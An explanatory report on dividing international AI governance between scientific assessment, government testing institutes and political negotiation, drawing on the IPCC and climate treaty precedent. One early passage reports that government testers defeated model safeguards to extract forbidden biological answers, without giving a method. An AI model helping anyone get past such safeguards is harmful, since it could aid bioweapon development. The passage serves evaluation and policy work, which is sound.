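# The division of labour between scientific assessment, technical testing and political negotiation in international AI governance

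## What is the proposed division of labour, and which bodies are involved?

International AI governance is governments' effort to agree on how to handle artificial intelligence (AI) across borders. Many proposals for it have panels of scientists assess the evidence, government institutes test AI models, and states agree norms in forums such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the G7 group of rich democracies and the United Nations. The usual precedent is climate policy, where the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses research and states negotiate under a separate treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023), then British prime minister, named the IPCC as the inspiration for the first international expert report on AI.

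Assessment means gathering and weighing existing research to report what scientists know, dispute and do not know, without recommending a policy. Testing, also called evaluation, means running experiments on a particular AI model to measure what it can do and how well its safeguards work. Norm-setting means governments agreeing on principles, codes, standards or treaties, whether binding or not. Layering means giving these functions to separate bodies, each of which passes its results to the next. UN News (2026) describes part of such an arrangement, in which a scientific panel with no regulatory role informs a meeting where member states discuss how to manage AI.

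### One question, three jobs

Suppose a government wants to know whether an AI model could help a person with no training in biology to make a dangerous virus.

Technical testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, run experiments. In one, the Institute had non-experts write step-by-step laboratory protocols for viral recovery, which means producing working virus from genetic material. Some used leading AI models and the others had only the internet. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 reports that the people with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities, so if one in five people had succeeded with the internet alone, a little over half would have succeeded with AI. The Institute also attacks the safeguards that companies build into their models. In two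 tests six months apart, each on a different model, its experts found a way to extract answers to forbidden biological questions, which took ten minutes of expert time in the earlier test and more than seven hours in the later one.

AI that helps a novice write a good protocol may not help them carry it out, so experiments that measure laboratory work can give different results from tests on paper. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, half of them with access to the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety classifiers off. The tasks were a harmless stand-in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the novices with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, against 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. This difference could easily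 be due to chance. The trial could also easily have missed a real effect, because so few people finished in either group; its designers had planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with AI and 18.8 per cent without. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that novices with AI had about 1.4 times the success rate of the others on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a handicap) to 2.62.

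Assessment starts from conflicting results like these. In the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (the Safety Report), Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged the evidence of real-world help to novices to be mixed. One recent study had found substantial help on proxy tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found little or none, but they used small samples, possibly unrepresentative participants and models that soon went out of date. Bengio and colleagues explained that the evidence is thin because research on actual weapons may breach national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, so scientists use harmless substitutes. They also noted that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, had helped to fund a further study of novices, whose results were not yet available. Hong and colleagues, whose funders include the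 Forum, published their trial on 18 February 2026, the same month as the Safety Report.

Many AI tools for biology are free for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues wrote that policymakers can restrict these tools or support their development for beneficial research, but did not say which is better. Assessments that inform policy choices without recommending one are customarily called "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

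That leaves governments to decide what to require. They could demand tests before a model's release, set a minimum standard for safeguards, oblige suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders, or wait for better evidence. The choice depends on how much risk a society will accept and how much legitimate research it will hamper to reduce that risk, which experiments cannot settle. Where governments have set no requirement, companies decide for themselves. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

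### The bodies

The first bodies for assessment and for testing both date from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, though they had different backers. Twenty-nine countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union (EU) agreed to support what became the Safety Report. Its founding statement, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report* (2023), provides for a synthesis of existing research chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. The Safety Report is a publication, but it has a chair, a secretariat and rules of procedure, as an organisation would. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. UK AISI, which is also a testing body, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat.

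A much smaller group agreed on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten technology companies, but not China, India or Brazil, which had all backed the expert report. The same statement announced the UK's AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in 2025. "Safety institute" is the general name for a government body that studies and tests advanced AI. The American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to evaluate models before release, after earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

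In November 2024 several governments joined their AI safety institutes and similar offices in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network). Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change and names the UK as coordinator.

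The United Nations, which has a far wider membership, acted later. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a single resolution, created a panel for assessment and a forum for governments, and excluded military matters from the work of both. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from the same country or employer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested a council of 40 member states alongside a committee of experts, but the Assembly did not create the council. Bengio co-chairs the UN Panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, so he leads both main assessments. Two other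 members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual forum that lasts up to two days. All 193 UN member states can take part, along with companies, researchers and civil society groups. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of each session.

The OECD is a Paris-based organisation of 38 mostly high-income countries that has operated since 1961. Its members adopted a set of AI principles in 2019. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. It has met since the 1970s and has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, it launched the Hiroshima Process, a set of guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers.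 The OECD runs the framework through which companies report on how they follow the code.

The AI summits began at Bletchley and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. They have no permanent organisation. A different government hosts each one and chooses the guests and the theme.

The table below lists each body with the text that created it or assigned its work on AI. The last column shows the function the body would have in a layered system, which may differ from the one in its founding text.

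| Body | Founding text | Assigned function |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Report | Chair's statement on the "State of the Science" report, Bletchley, November 2023 | Assessment |
| UN Panel | General Assembly resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Assessment |
| UK AISI | Chair's statement on safety testing, Bletchley, November 2023 | Testing |
| The Network | Mission statement of its members, November 2024 | Testing |
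| OECD | OECD Convention, 1960; for AI, the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, 2019 | Norm-setting |
| G7 | No charter; for AI, the Hiroshima Process documents, 2023 | Norm-setting |
| Global Dialogue | General Assembly resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Norm-setting |
| AI summits | No charter; the series began with the Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Norm-setting |

The main dates run as follows:

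- November 2023: Bletchley summit; start of the Safety Report and of the UK institute
- May 2024: Seoul summit
- September 2024: UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact, which promises a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI
- November 2024: launch of the Network
- January 2025: first full edition of the Safety Report
- February 2025: Paris summit
- August 2025: General Assembly resolution on the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue
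- December 2025: new name for the Network
- February 2026: second edition of the Safety Report; New Delhi summit
- May 2026: update of the Hiroshima Process reporting framework
- June 2026: G7 summit at Évian, France
- July 2026: first report of the UN Panel; first Global Dialogue, in Geneva
- May 2027 (planned): second Global Dialogue, in New York, informed by the UN Panel's next annual report

### Four checks

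The same four checks help to establish whether each of these bodies works as assumed in the layered scheme, which is largely a question of fact.

1. Does its mandate name one function or several? The evidence is the founding text, and above all its verbs. To "synthesise" research is assessment, to "evaluate" a model is testing, and to "agree" on principles is norm-setting. For a body with no charter, such as the G7, the nearest equivalent is the statement in which its leaders launched the work on AI.

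2. Do its outputs stay within that function? A body with a narrow mandate may still publish widely. An assessment strays if it presents new experiments of its own or tells governments what to do, and a testing institute strays if it recommends laws. Some cases are hard to place. The finding that AI multiplies a novice's odds by 4.7 is a measurement, but a tester who calls the model too dangerous to release has also decided how much danger is acceptable.

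3. Who approves the text? What counts is who can change or block the wording. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. For the first Safety Report, the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gave Bengio the final say, and members of the advisory panel who still disagreed could have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) rests on broad consensus among the 40 experts, none of whom had to endorse every point. Governments that have approved a text will find it harder to disown, but they have also had the chance to soften it.

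4. Is there a named recipient for the result? Layering depends on each body handing its work to another. The UN General Assembly requires the UN Panel to present its annual report at the Global Dialogue. Test results are more delicate, since they can expose a company's secrets or show an attacker where a model is weak. At Bletchley the governments planned to share them with other countries where a model would be in use, but only where they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". A recipient may also be under no duty to act on what it receives, so this check covers delivery and not effect.

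## How do the IPCC and the UN climate convention divide their work?

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988 to assess what scientists knew about human-caused climate change, its effects and the possible responses. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990. Governments then negotiated the UNFCCC and adopted it in May 1992. The IPCC does not belong to the treaty and sets no targets. States that have joined the treaty meet every year in a Conference of the Parties (COP), where they negotiated the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015.

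According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026), the IPCC has 195 member countries and does no research or monitoring of its own. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to review thousands of published papers. They work in three groups, on physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation (cutting emissions). Each group produces a volume with a short summary for policymakers, and a synthesis report combines the three. The IPCC completed its assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023, five to nine years apart.

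### How a report is made

An IPCC report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. The member governments, meeting as the Panel, then decide whether to commission the report and agree its scope, outline, schedule and budget (IPCC, 2018). Some governments have used this stage to try to keep subjects out, opposing references to "fossil fuel" or to national pledges under the Paris Agreement.

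Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. A bureau of experts elected by the governments chooses from the nominees and can add others based on their publications. The authors write a first draft from the literature and must include competing views that have significant scientific support. Other experts normally have eight weeks to comment. A second draft goes to experts and governments together for at least another eight weeks, and each government returns a single set of comments.

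At the end, governments meet to approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with authors present to check that it still agrees with the chapters. Since the IPCC works by consensus, one determined delegation can get a sentence softened or removed, but inserting a claim that the chapters do not support is much harder. In Berlin in April 2014, for example, governments cut several graphs of emissions by country income group from a summary, but the graphs remained in the underlying report.

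The other texts get less scrutiny, and the IPCC has a separate word for each level of consent.

| Text | Who drafts it | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for policymakers | Co-chairs of the working group, with authors | Approve it line by line |
| Longer part of the synthesis report | A team under the IPCC chair | Adopt it section by section |
| Full chapters | Lead authors | Accept them as comprehensive, objective and balanced |
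| Technical papers | Lead authors | Comment on drafts, without formal consent |

Each full volume must carry a notice on its cover that governments accepted it but did not approve it in detail. After that acceptance, authors may make only minor edits and changes needed to match the summary. Governments' negotiations over the summary can therefore lead to changes in the scientific text it is based on.

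*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), a paper from an expert workshop on AI, credits this procedure with a high level of political support, which helps findings pass directly into national and international policy. But it also notes that an assessment cycle is slow, and that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts for the sake of compromise.

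The finished report goes to the convention's Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice (SBSTA). Despite its name, SBSTA is a meeting of government delegates, open to every party to the treaty. The delegates discuss the report with its authors and draft conclusions for the COP. The COP or one of its subsidiary bodies can also ask the IPCC for a technical paper based on its existing reports. If the IPCC's bureau agrees, authors write the paper and send it to the convention.

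### The report on 1.5°C

In Paris in December 2015, states agreed to hold global warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Small island states had pushed for the lower figure, but researchers had published little on how a world at 1.5°C would differ from one at 2°C. The conference therefore invited the IPCC to produce a special report in 2018 on the impacts of 1.5°C of warming and the emission pathways leading to it. The IPCC accepted in 2016, and governments approved the report's summary in Incheon, South Korea, in October 2018.

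The IPCC's *Global Warming of 1.5°C* stayed policy-relevant but non-prescriptive on a charged question by giving states evidence about the 1.5°C limit without telling them to aim for it. It found that in pathways with little or no overshoot of that limit, global carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. It also found that coral reefs would decline by a further 70 to 90 per cent at 1.5°C, and by more than 99 per cent at 2°C.

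Two months later the report came before SBSTA at COP24 in Katowice, Poland. Most countries wanted to "welcome" it, but Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. All four belonged to the IPCC, whose members had just approved the report's summary by consensus. That approval covered only a description of the evidence, whereas welcoming the report in Katowice might have committed them to act on it. SBSTA reached no agreement. The COP's final decision welcomed the report's "timely completion" but not its findings, and invited countries to make use of the report. SBSTA ended its discussion of the report in June 2019 with a short text that thanked the IPCC.

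Although the handover failed, the report could still matter because national governments could read it directly. British ministers asked their climate advisers for new advice within days of its publication, and Parliament made net zero by 2050 a legal target in June 2019. At COP26 in Glasgow in 2021, states included the 45 per cent figure in their agreed text. Line-by-line approval had not stopped governments from disputing the report, but it perhaps made the numbers harder to attack once other states took them up.

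### Shared governments and shared methods

Judging by its procedures, the IPCC is a body of governments that uses scientists' judgement under strict rules, although it is known as a scientific body that hands its findings to politicians. The same states commission the assessment, approve its summary and then negotiate over it under the UN climate convention. IPCC co-chairs must even try to avoid holding government reviews during the convention's meetings. The separation consists mostly of different meetings and different rules about what may count as an argument.

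Besides assessing research, the IPCC writes the methods that states use to count their emissions, through its Task Force on National Greenhouse Gas Inventories. The IPCC approved guidance in 2000 and 2003 and full guidelines in 2006, and adopted a refinement in 2019. Two more volumes are in preparation, one on short-lived pollutants and one on removing and storing carbon dioxide. In 2018, states adopted rules for the Paris Agreement that require every party to use the 2006 guidelines. It took this decision by the negotiating body to make the IPCC's guidelines binding.

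For most sources the basic calculation is simple:

emissions = activity × emission factor

The activity might be the amount of coal a country burned, and the factor is the carbon dioxide released per unit of coal. A government without its own measurements can use the IPCC's default values, under which a tonne of ordinary bituminous coal produces about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Governments with better data can use factors specific to their own fuels, or detailed models.

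Some choices in the method have political consequences. A power station that burns wood adds no carbon dioxide to its country's energy total, because the country where the trees grew is supposed to count the loss from its forests. This prevents double counting, but it also lets a country report lower emissions when it replaces coal with imported wood pellets. Negotiators made other choices themselves. In its 2013 volume on physical science, the IPCC calculated that a tonne of methane warms the planet as much as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years, or 84 tonnes over 20 years. Scientific evidence alone cannot settle which period a society should care about, and states chose 100 years for their Paris reports.

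### Who does the measuring?

Climate policy has no equivalent of the testing layer in the proposals for AI. National weather services, space agencies, universities and research institutes measure the climate, mostly with funding from their own governments. Several groups in different countries independently calculate the average global temperature from overlapping sets of readings and publish their methods. IPCC authors compare the results.

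Governments mostly calculate their own emissions and report the totals to the convention, whose secretariat organises teams of experts to review them. The reviewers can question a method or ask for a correction, but the figures still come from the governments, which have the most at stake.

Outside researchers can partly check the emissions that countries report. Carbon Brief, a climate news outlet, reports in its *Q&A* (2026) on the American exit from the climate bodies that the United States failed to submit its emissions data in 2025, in breach of its treaty obligations. Robbie Andrew of the Norwegian research institute CICERO told the outlet that independent groups could get "pretty close" to the official carbon dioxide estimates because the US Energy Information Administration still published detailed energy figures, though he saw no guarantee that it would continue. Emissions from farming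 and land use are far harder to estimate from outside. William Lamb of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research added that the IPCC often uses third-party data, but that national inventories remain important.

The climate precedent is therefore a much stronger argument for separating assessment from negotiation than for having a separate international testing body. Climate measurement works, to the extent that it does, because many institutions can observe the same atmosphere and anyone can recalculate a country's emissions from public energy statistics.

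### A dispute over dates and a departing member

The IPCC's member governments cannot agree when to publish its seventh assessment, which is now under way. Every five years, states carry out a global stocktake, a formal review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement. The second is due to end at COP33 in late 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three volumes of the assessment finished by then. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, arguing that a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of review and allow wider participation (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*).

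Delegates at the October session in Addis Ababa failed for the sixth time in a row to settle the question, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). They did reduce their proposals to four, which Bomzan (2026) sets out in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
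|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Bomzan is sympathetic to the slower schedules. Authors were selected only in August 2025, so finishing early would leave them about three years, and tying the science to a political calendar could politicise it. The stocktake's technical phase also ends in June 2028. Only the volume on physical science would be ready by then under any of the four options, and even the fastest schedules would deliver the other two only in time for the political decisions. The argument for the faster schedules is that evidence on impacts and mitigation is of little use to a review that has already finished. The convention's executive secretary, Simon Stiell, has taken this side. At the March session in Bangkok,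 he reminded the IPCC that 194 nations at COP30 had stressed the importance of its work to the stocktake (Carbon Brief, 2026).

Governments also left Addis Ababa without agreeing a budget. They resumed talks online in December and agreed a 2027 budget early on the 4th. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that they postponed the decision on the AR7 timetable until a session in Singapore in March 2027. The IPCC announced that work on all its planned reports could continue. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the group on physical science, called the announcement "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would continue under very difficult conditions. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had warned in April that all three volumes could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the schedule before the end of 2026. If he was right, the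 faster options are no longer possible, though nobody has formally withdrawn them.

Negotiations under the convention are doing no better. Matiashe (2026) reported in *COP31 Ends in Deadlock, Leaving Ethiopia To Pick up the Pieces* that COP31 ended in November 2026 without a cover decision, the overall political text of a summit.

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the UNFCCC, the IPCC and 64 other organisations. A notice to the UNFCCC's parties, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), dates the withdrawal from the treaty to 27 February 2026, with effect a year later. American law is unsettled on whether a president may leave a treaty that the Senate approved without asking the Senate again. The United States could still attend the climate talks as an observer.

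A government can stay away from the IPCC but cannot formally leave it, because any member of the UN or the WMO is entitled to take part. In March 2025 the United States missed an IPCC session for the first time since 1988. NASA ended its contract to support the working group on mitigation. Carbon Brief calculates that the United States had provided about $67 million, or about 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, but it paid nothing in 2025. In March 2026 the head of the UN Environment Programme warned that the IPCC was spending more than it received.

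American scientists are still taking part in the IPCC's work without their government. The government nominated no authors for the seventh assessment, but 55 people at US institutions are writing for it, and universities and philanthropies have raised money for their travel. On present plans, they will help to write the chapters, but no American official will take part in approving the summaries. This may do little harm to the chapters, but the summaries will lack the consent of the world's second-largest emitter, and obtaining governments' consent was the main reason to have them approve the summaries.

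### Two panels with other rules

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which governments founded in 2012, is the body most similar to the IPCC. Its member states agree the scope of each assessment and approve the summary. Pouget and colleagues describe this approval as typically less detailed than the IPCC's, although the platform's own rules also define approval as line-by-line agreement. A clearer difference is that IPBES forms expert groups for each subject and dissolves them afterwards, while the IPCC keeps three permanent groups. IPBES also makes more room for indigenous and local knowledge, and has a mandate to develop policy tools and train people to use its findings. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) puts the IPBES assessment cycle at three years, against six or seven for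 the IPCC and one for the UN Panel. IPBES is also among the bodies the United States is leaving.

The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) is older and much smaller than the IPCC. The General Assembly created it in 1955, when nuclear powers were testing weapons in the open air and governments disagreed about the danger of fallout. Scientists represent its 31 member states at annual sessions in Vienna, where they examine and agree on assessments of radiation exposure and its effects. The assessments use published research and data from governments, and the committee reports to the General Assembly.

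The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body of experts, uses UNSCEAR's findings to recommend dose limits. UNSCEAR sets no safety limits itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency draws on the work of both bodies when it writes safety standards, and national regulators decide what to enforce. This arrangement is closer to layering than the climate one because a separate body, sitting between the assessment and the standard, judges how much exposure people should accept.

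## Who has proposed such a division for AI, and what would each body do?

A few months before the Bletchley summit, eleven researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities sketched a set of international bodies for AI. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, began by listing eight functions that such bodies might need to perform. Four concern science and technology: safety research, building expert consensus, developing advanced AI and spreading access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as computer chips. They then grouped the functions into four possible institutions:

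- A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to agree on risks and opportunities, in the manner of the IPCC.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help governments adopt them and perhaps check compliance.
- An AI Safety Project would carry out technical research on a large scale, like the particle physics laboratory CERN.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced systems and give poorer countries access to them.

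The Commission would carry out assessments and the Governance Organization would set norms. Ho and colleagues wanted "a clear buffer" between the experts and the policymakers who act for their states' interests, but they expected it to be weaker than in climate policy. A recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, whereas little research existed on the risks of advanced AI. No established discipline would hold state-nominated experts to shared standards of evidence. Ho and colleagues therefore doubted that a commission with broad political representation could reach a useful consensus, and thought smaller, less formal panels might respond faster.

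Two of the bodies would test models. The Safety Project would do so as part of safety research, to understand the models, and the Governance Organization would do so as part of monitoring, to check whether developers have followed the rules. They might run identical experiments, but the Safety Project could work with whichever companies cooperate, while the Governance Organization would also need access to companies that don't want to be tested.

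Even research access could be hard to negotiate, because companies fear that outsiders will copy their models. Ho and colleagues noted that testers can do much of their work through the kind of interface customers use. Studying a model's inner workings requires its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, but researchers could often use older and less sensitive models for that.

The roles of the four institutions could overlap. Ho and colleagues called the Commission and the Safety Project "an obvious pairing", since the Commission could begin to produce its own evidence if it was short of it, and the Safety Project could begin to summarise its field. They cared much more about protecting scientists from political pressure than about separating assessment from experiments.

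### The UN advisers' plan

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, came closest to copying the climate arrangement. Its seven recommendations start from a gap in membership. Seven countries had joined all of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD principles and the Bletchley Declaration, while 118 had joined none.

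The advisers proposed a scientific panel of 30 to 50 experts, who would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties. The panel would also write quarterly digests on how AI could help poorer countries develop, and special reports when new risks emerged. Governments would discuss the panel's findings at a policy dialogue twice a year. The advisers compared the link between the panel and the dialogue to the one between the IPCC and the UN climate conference.

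The comparison overstates the dialogue's role. States would use it to share good practice, look for common approaches and, if they wished, report serious AI incidents, but not to negotiate commitments. They would discuss the panel's reports only "as appropriate".

A third body, the AI standards exchange, would deal with technical standards. By June 2024, three of the main standards publishers had adopted 117 standards related to AI, up from three in 2018. Many of these standards used words such as "fairness" and "safety" without an agreed definition. The exchange would keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring and evaluating AI, debate their quality and identify gaps, but it would not write standards itself. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the panel, the dialogue and the exchange.

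Some of the panel's duties come close to setting norms. Its representatives would sit on the standards exchange, and it could use special reports to point out "significant gaps in the governance landscape". The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI also wanted the panel to coordinate work on what counts as an open AI model. Companies disagree about how much of a model they must publish before calling it open, and the answer affects their business as well as safety.

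The plan contains almost nothing on who would test models. The panel "would not necessarily conduct its own research". The advisers mentioned the new safety institutes and the institutes' wish for consistent methods, but gave the institutes no part in the structure. A proposed global fund could pay for testing tools in countries that lack them.

The advisers considered an international agency with powers to verify that states kept their obligations and to investigate incidents. It might also write safety standards and monitor dangerous systems. Like Ho and colleagues' Governance Organization, it would combine norm-setting with a form of testing. The advisers decided that nobody had yet made the case for such an agency and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They also warned that waiting for a clear threat could leave too little time to respond. Possible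 reasons to reconsider included the prospect of AI that nobody could control or trace to a responsible person, company or state.

### Two reports at different speeds

In 2024, Pouget and colleagues proposed dividing assessment itself between two bodies. Their paper came out of a workshop run by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They thought no single report could be quick, rigorous, broad and acceptable to every government. Peer review improves reliability but excludes much of the newest evidence, which companies hold. A narrow focus on dangerous AI allows depth but would frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the economic benefits. Covering those benefits too would take longer and give governments more to dispute.

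They proposed that the UN publish a broad report every few years on both risks and benefits, with governments closely involved, as they are in the IPCC. The report would be valuable partly for the negotiation itself, because the officials who worked on the text would also take part in other international meetings and in policymaking at home. A group of independent academics would publish a separate report, at least once a year, covering only the risks of advanced AI. Governments might endorse the second report's list of questions, but the academics would control the text. This independence would matter most for forecasts and scenarios, where the evidence is weakest and political pressure could do the most damage.

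The annual report would follow on from the Safety Report and, like it, synthesise existing research rather than produce new research. Pouget and colleagues suggested that safety institutes could act as intermediaries between companies and scientists. An institute would receive confidential material, such as test results or figures on how people use a model, and remove or combine the sensitive parts before passing it on. The scientists could then use this material in their assessments without negotiating with each company.

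The two reports would need some connection. The UN could sign an agreement to request the annual report as evidence for its own, and the two groups could share advisers or attend each other's meetings. But if publication of the annual report depended on the UN process, a diplomatic dispute could delay both. If the academics were the UN's only source on advanced AI, states that felt excluded might reject the result. Pouget and colleagues pointed out that a good report can have influence without a formal link. For example, the UN drew on the Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change commissioned by the British government, in its own work.

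They preferred two reports, but said that if only one were possible, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable.

### Who should host the annual report?

The UK had organised the first Safety Report under a temporary mandate, so the annual report would need a permanent host. Pouget and colleagues judged three candidates against four criteria:

- Competence means having the money, expertise, experience and contacts to do the work.
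- Independence means drawing on many governments and companies without falling under the control of any of them.
- Robustness means being able to carry on through political or commercial disputes among members or funders.
- Global inclusiveness means attracting a broad range of countries and, as an absolute minimum, those most involved in developing and using advanced AI.

| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
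|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The Network was still only a plan in August 2024, and nobody knew whether it would have a secretariat or a budget. The British and American institutes had good technical staff and close contact with AI companies, but other institutes were very new. Pouget and colleagues expected the Network's small, friendly membership and technical focus to protect it from serious disputes. Its small membership also explains its low mark for inclusiveness.

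The OECD has long produced annual technical reports, such as its *Economic Outlook*, and was already working on the reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process. But its decisions require consensus among 38 governments, and other countries tend to see it as a club of rich countries. Pouget and colleagues cited the global tax treaty negotiations as a case where it had struggled to extend its work beyond its members.

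The International Science Council is a non-governmental federation of scientific organisations from around the world, including the US National Academies. It already brings scientific expertise to the UN. It often raises money project by project, so a large annual report would need new funders, who might try to influence it. It might also get less information from companies than a government body would.

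Pouget and colleagues did not pick a winner and described their marks as initial and relative, though they called the OECD "arguably a more reliable choice" than the institutes. However, their definition of inclusiveness seems stricter than their marks. China, a leading AI developer, was neither in the planned Network nor a member of the OECD, so neither host would have met the "absolute minimum" without special arrangements to include China. The International Science Council had the best claim to meet that minimum but the least certain funding.

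### A council that could amend the scientists' report

By the spring of 2025, UN member states were negotiating the design of the UN Panel. A first draft of the resolution, dated 19 March, proposed a committee of 20 experts and an advisory committee of 40 people serving in a personal capacity. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed replacing those 40 people with 40 governments, which the General Assembly would elect for three-year terms.

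The experts would write the annual report and send it to this council of states. Any member could record its disagreement in a footnote, but changing the wording would require a two-thirds vote of the council, as would approving the finished report. If all 40 governments voted, 27 would have to agree in either case, and 14 could block the change or the approval.

Morse and colleagues chose this rule because the panel would report every year and cover more disputed subjects than the IPCC, where consensus can take much longer. The rule would stop one government from holding up a sentence, as one can at the IPCC. But it would also let a large majority overrule the experts, without the IPCC's check that each change fits the underlying chapters.

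Governments would have less control over the panel's other publications. Four working groups would cover capabilities and risks, effects on society and the economy, access to AI, and sustainable development. Each would report twice a year and could also write on urgent topics. These texts would go to the expert committee but not to the council, and the public could read the drafts as soon as a working group had approved them. A finding removed from the annual report at a government's request might still appear in a working group's paper.

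Members of the expert committee could not have current jobs in government or industry, or significant income from either. Each working group could include up to three people with ties to industry. Companies and civil society would each have an advisory council, which could add a footnote to the annual report if its members were unanimous.

The safety institutes would also have a formal role, with UK AISI serving as vice-chair of the group on capabilities and risks on behalf of the wider community of institutes. Morse and colleagues hoped this would keep the panel's work consistent with the Safety Report and perhaps allow the two to merge. The group would look for an agreed definition of risk and suggest possible thresholds for evaluating it. Some thresholds are purely technical, such as a score that triggers further tests. But if a threshold marks the point where a danger becomes unacceptable,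 a scientific group with a testing institute as vice-chair would be helping to set a norm.

### A larger role for the safety institutes

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) goes further by putting the institutes at the centre of norm-setting. It draws on a definition by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who described safety institutes as state-backed, technocratic, domestic bodies whose functions include setting standards. The case for involving them is that they employ technical experts, already work with each other across borders and can gather the views of companies and researchers at home. Institutes that test models also learn which measurements work, and the people who write standards need that knowledge.

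The most active body setting international AI standards is a joint committee of two private organisations, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It works slowly, acting on members' proposals instead of setting its own agenda and normally revising a standard every five years. It sells most of its documents, which limits who can read them. The standards are voluntary, but a government can make one binding by citing it in a law.

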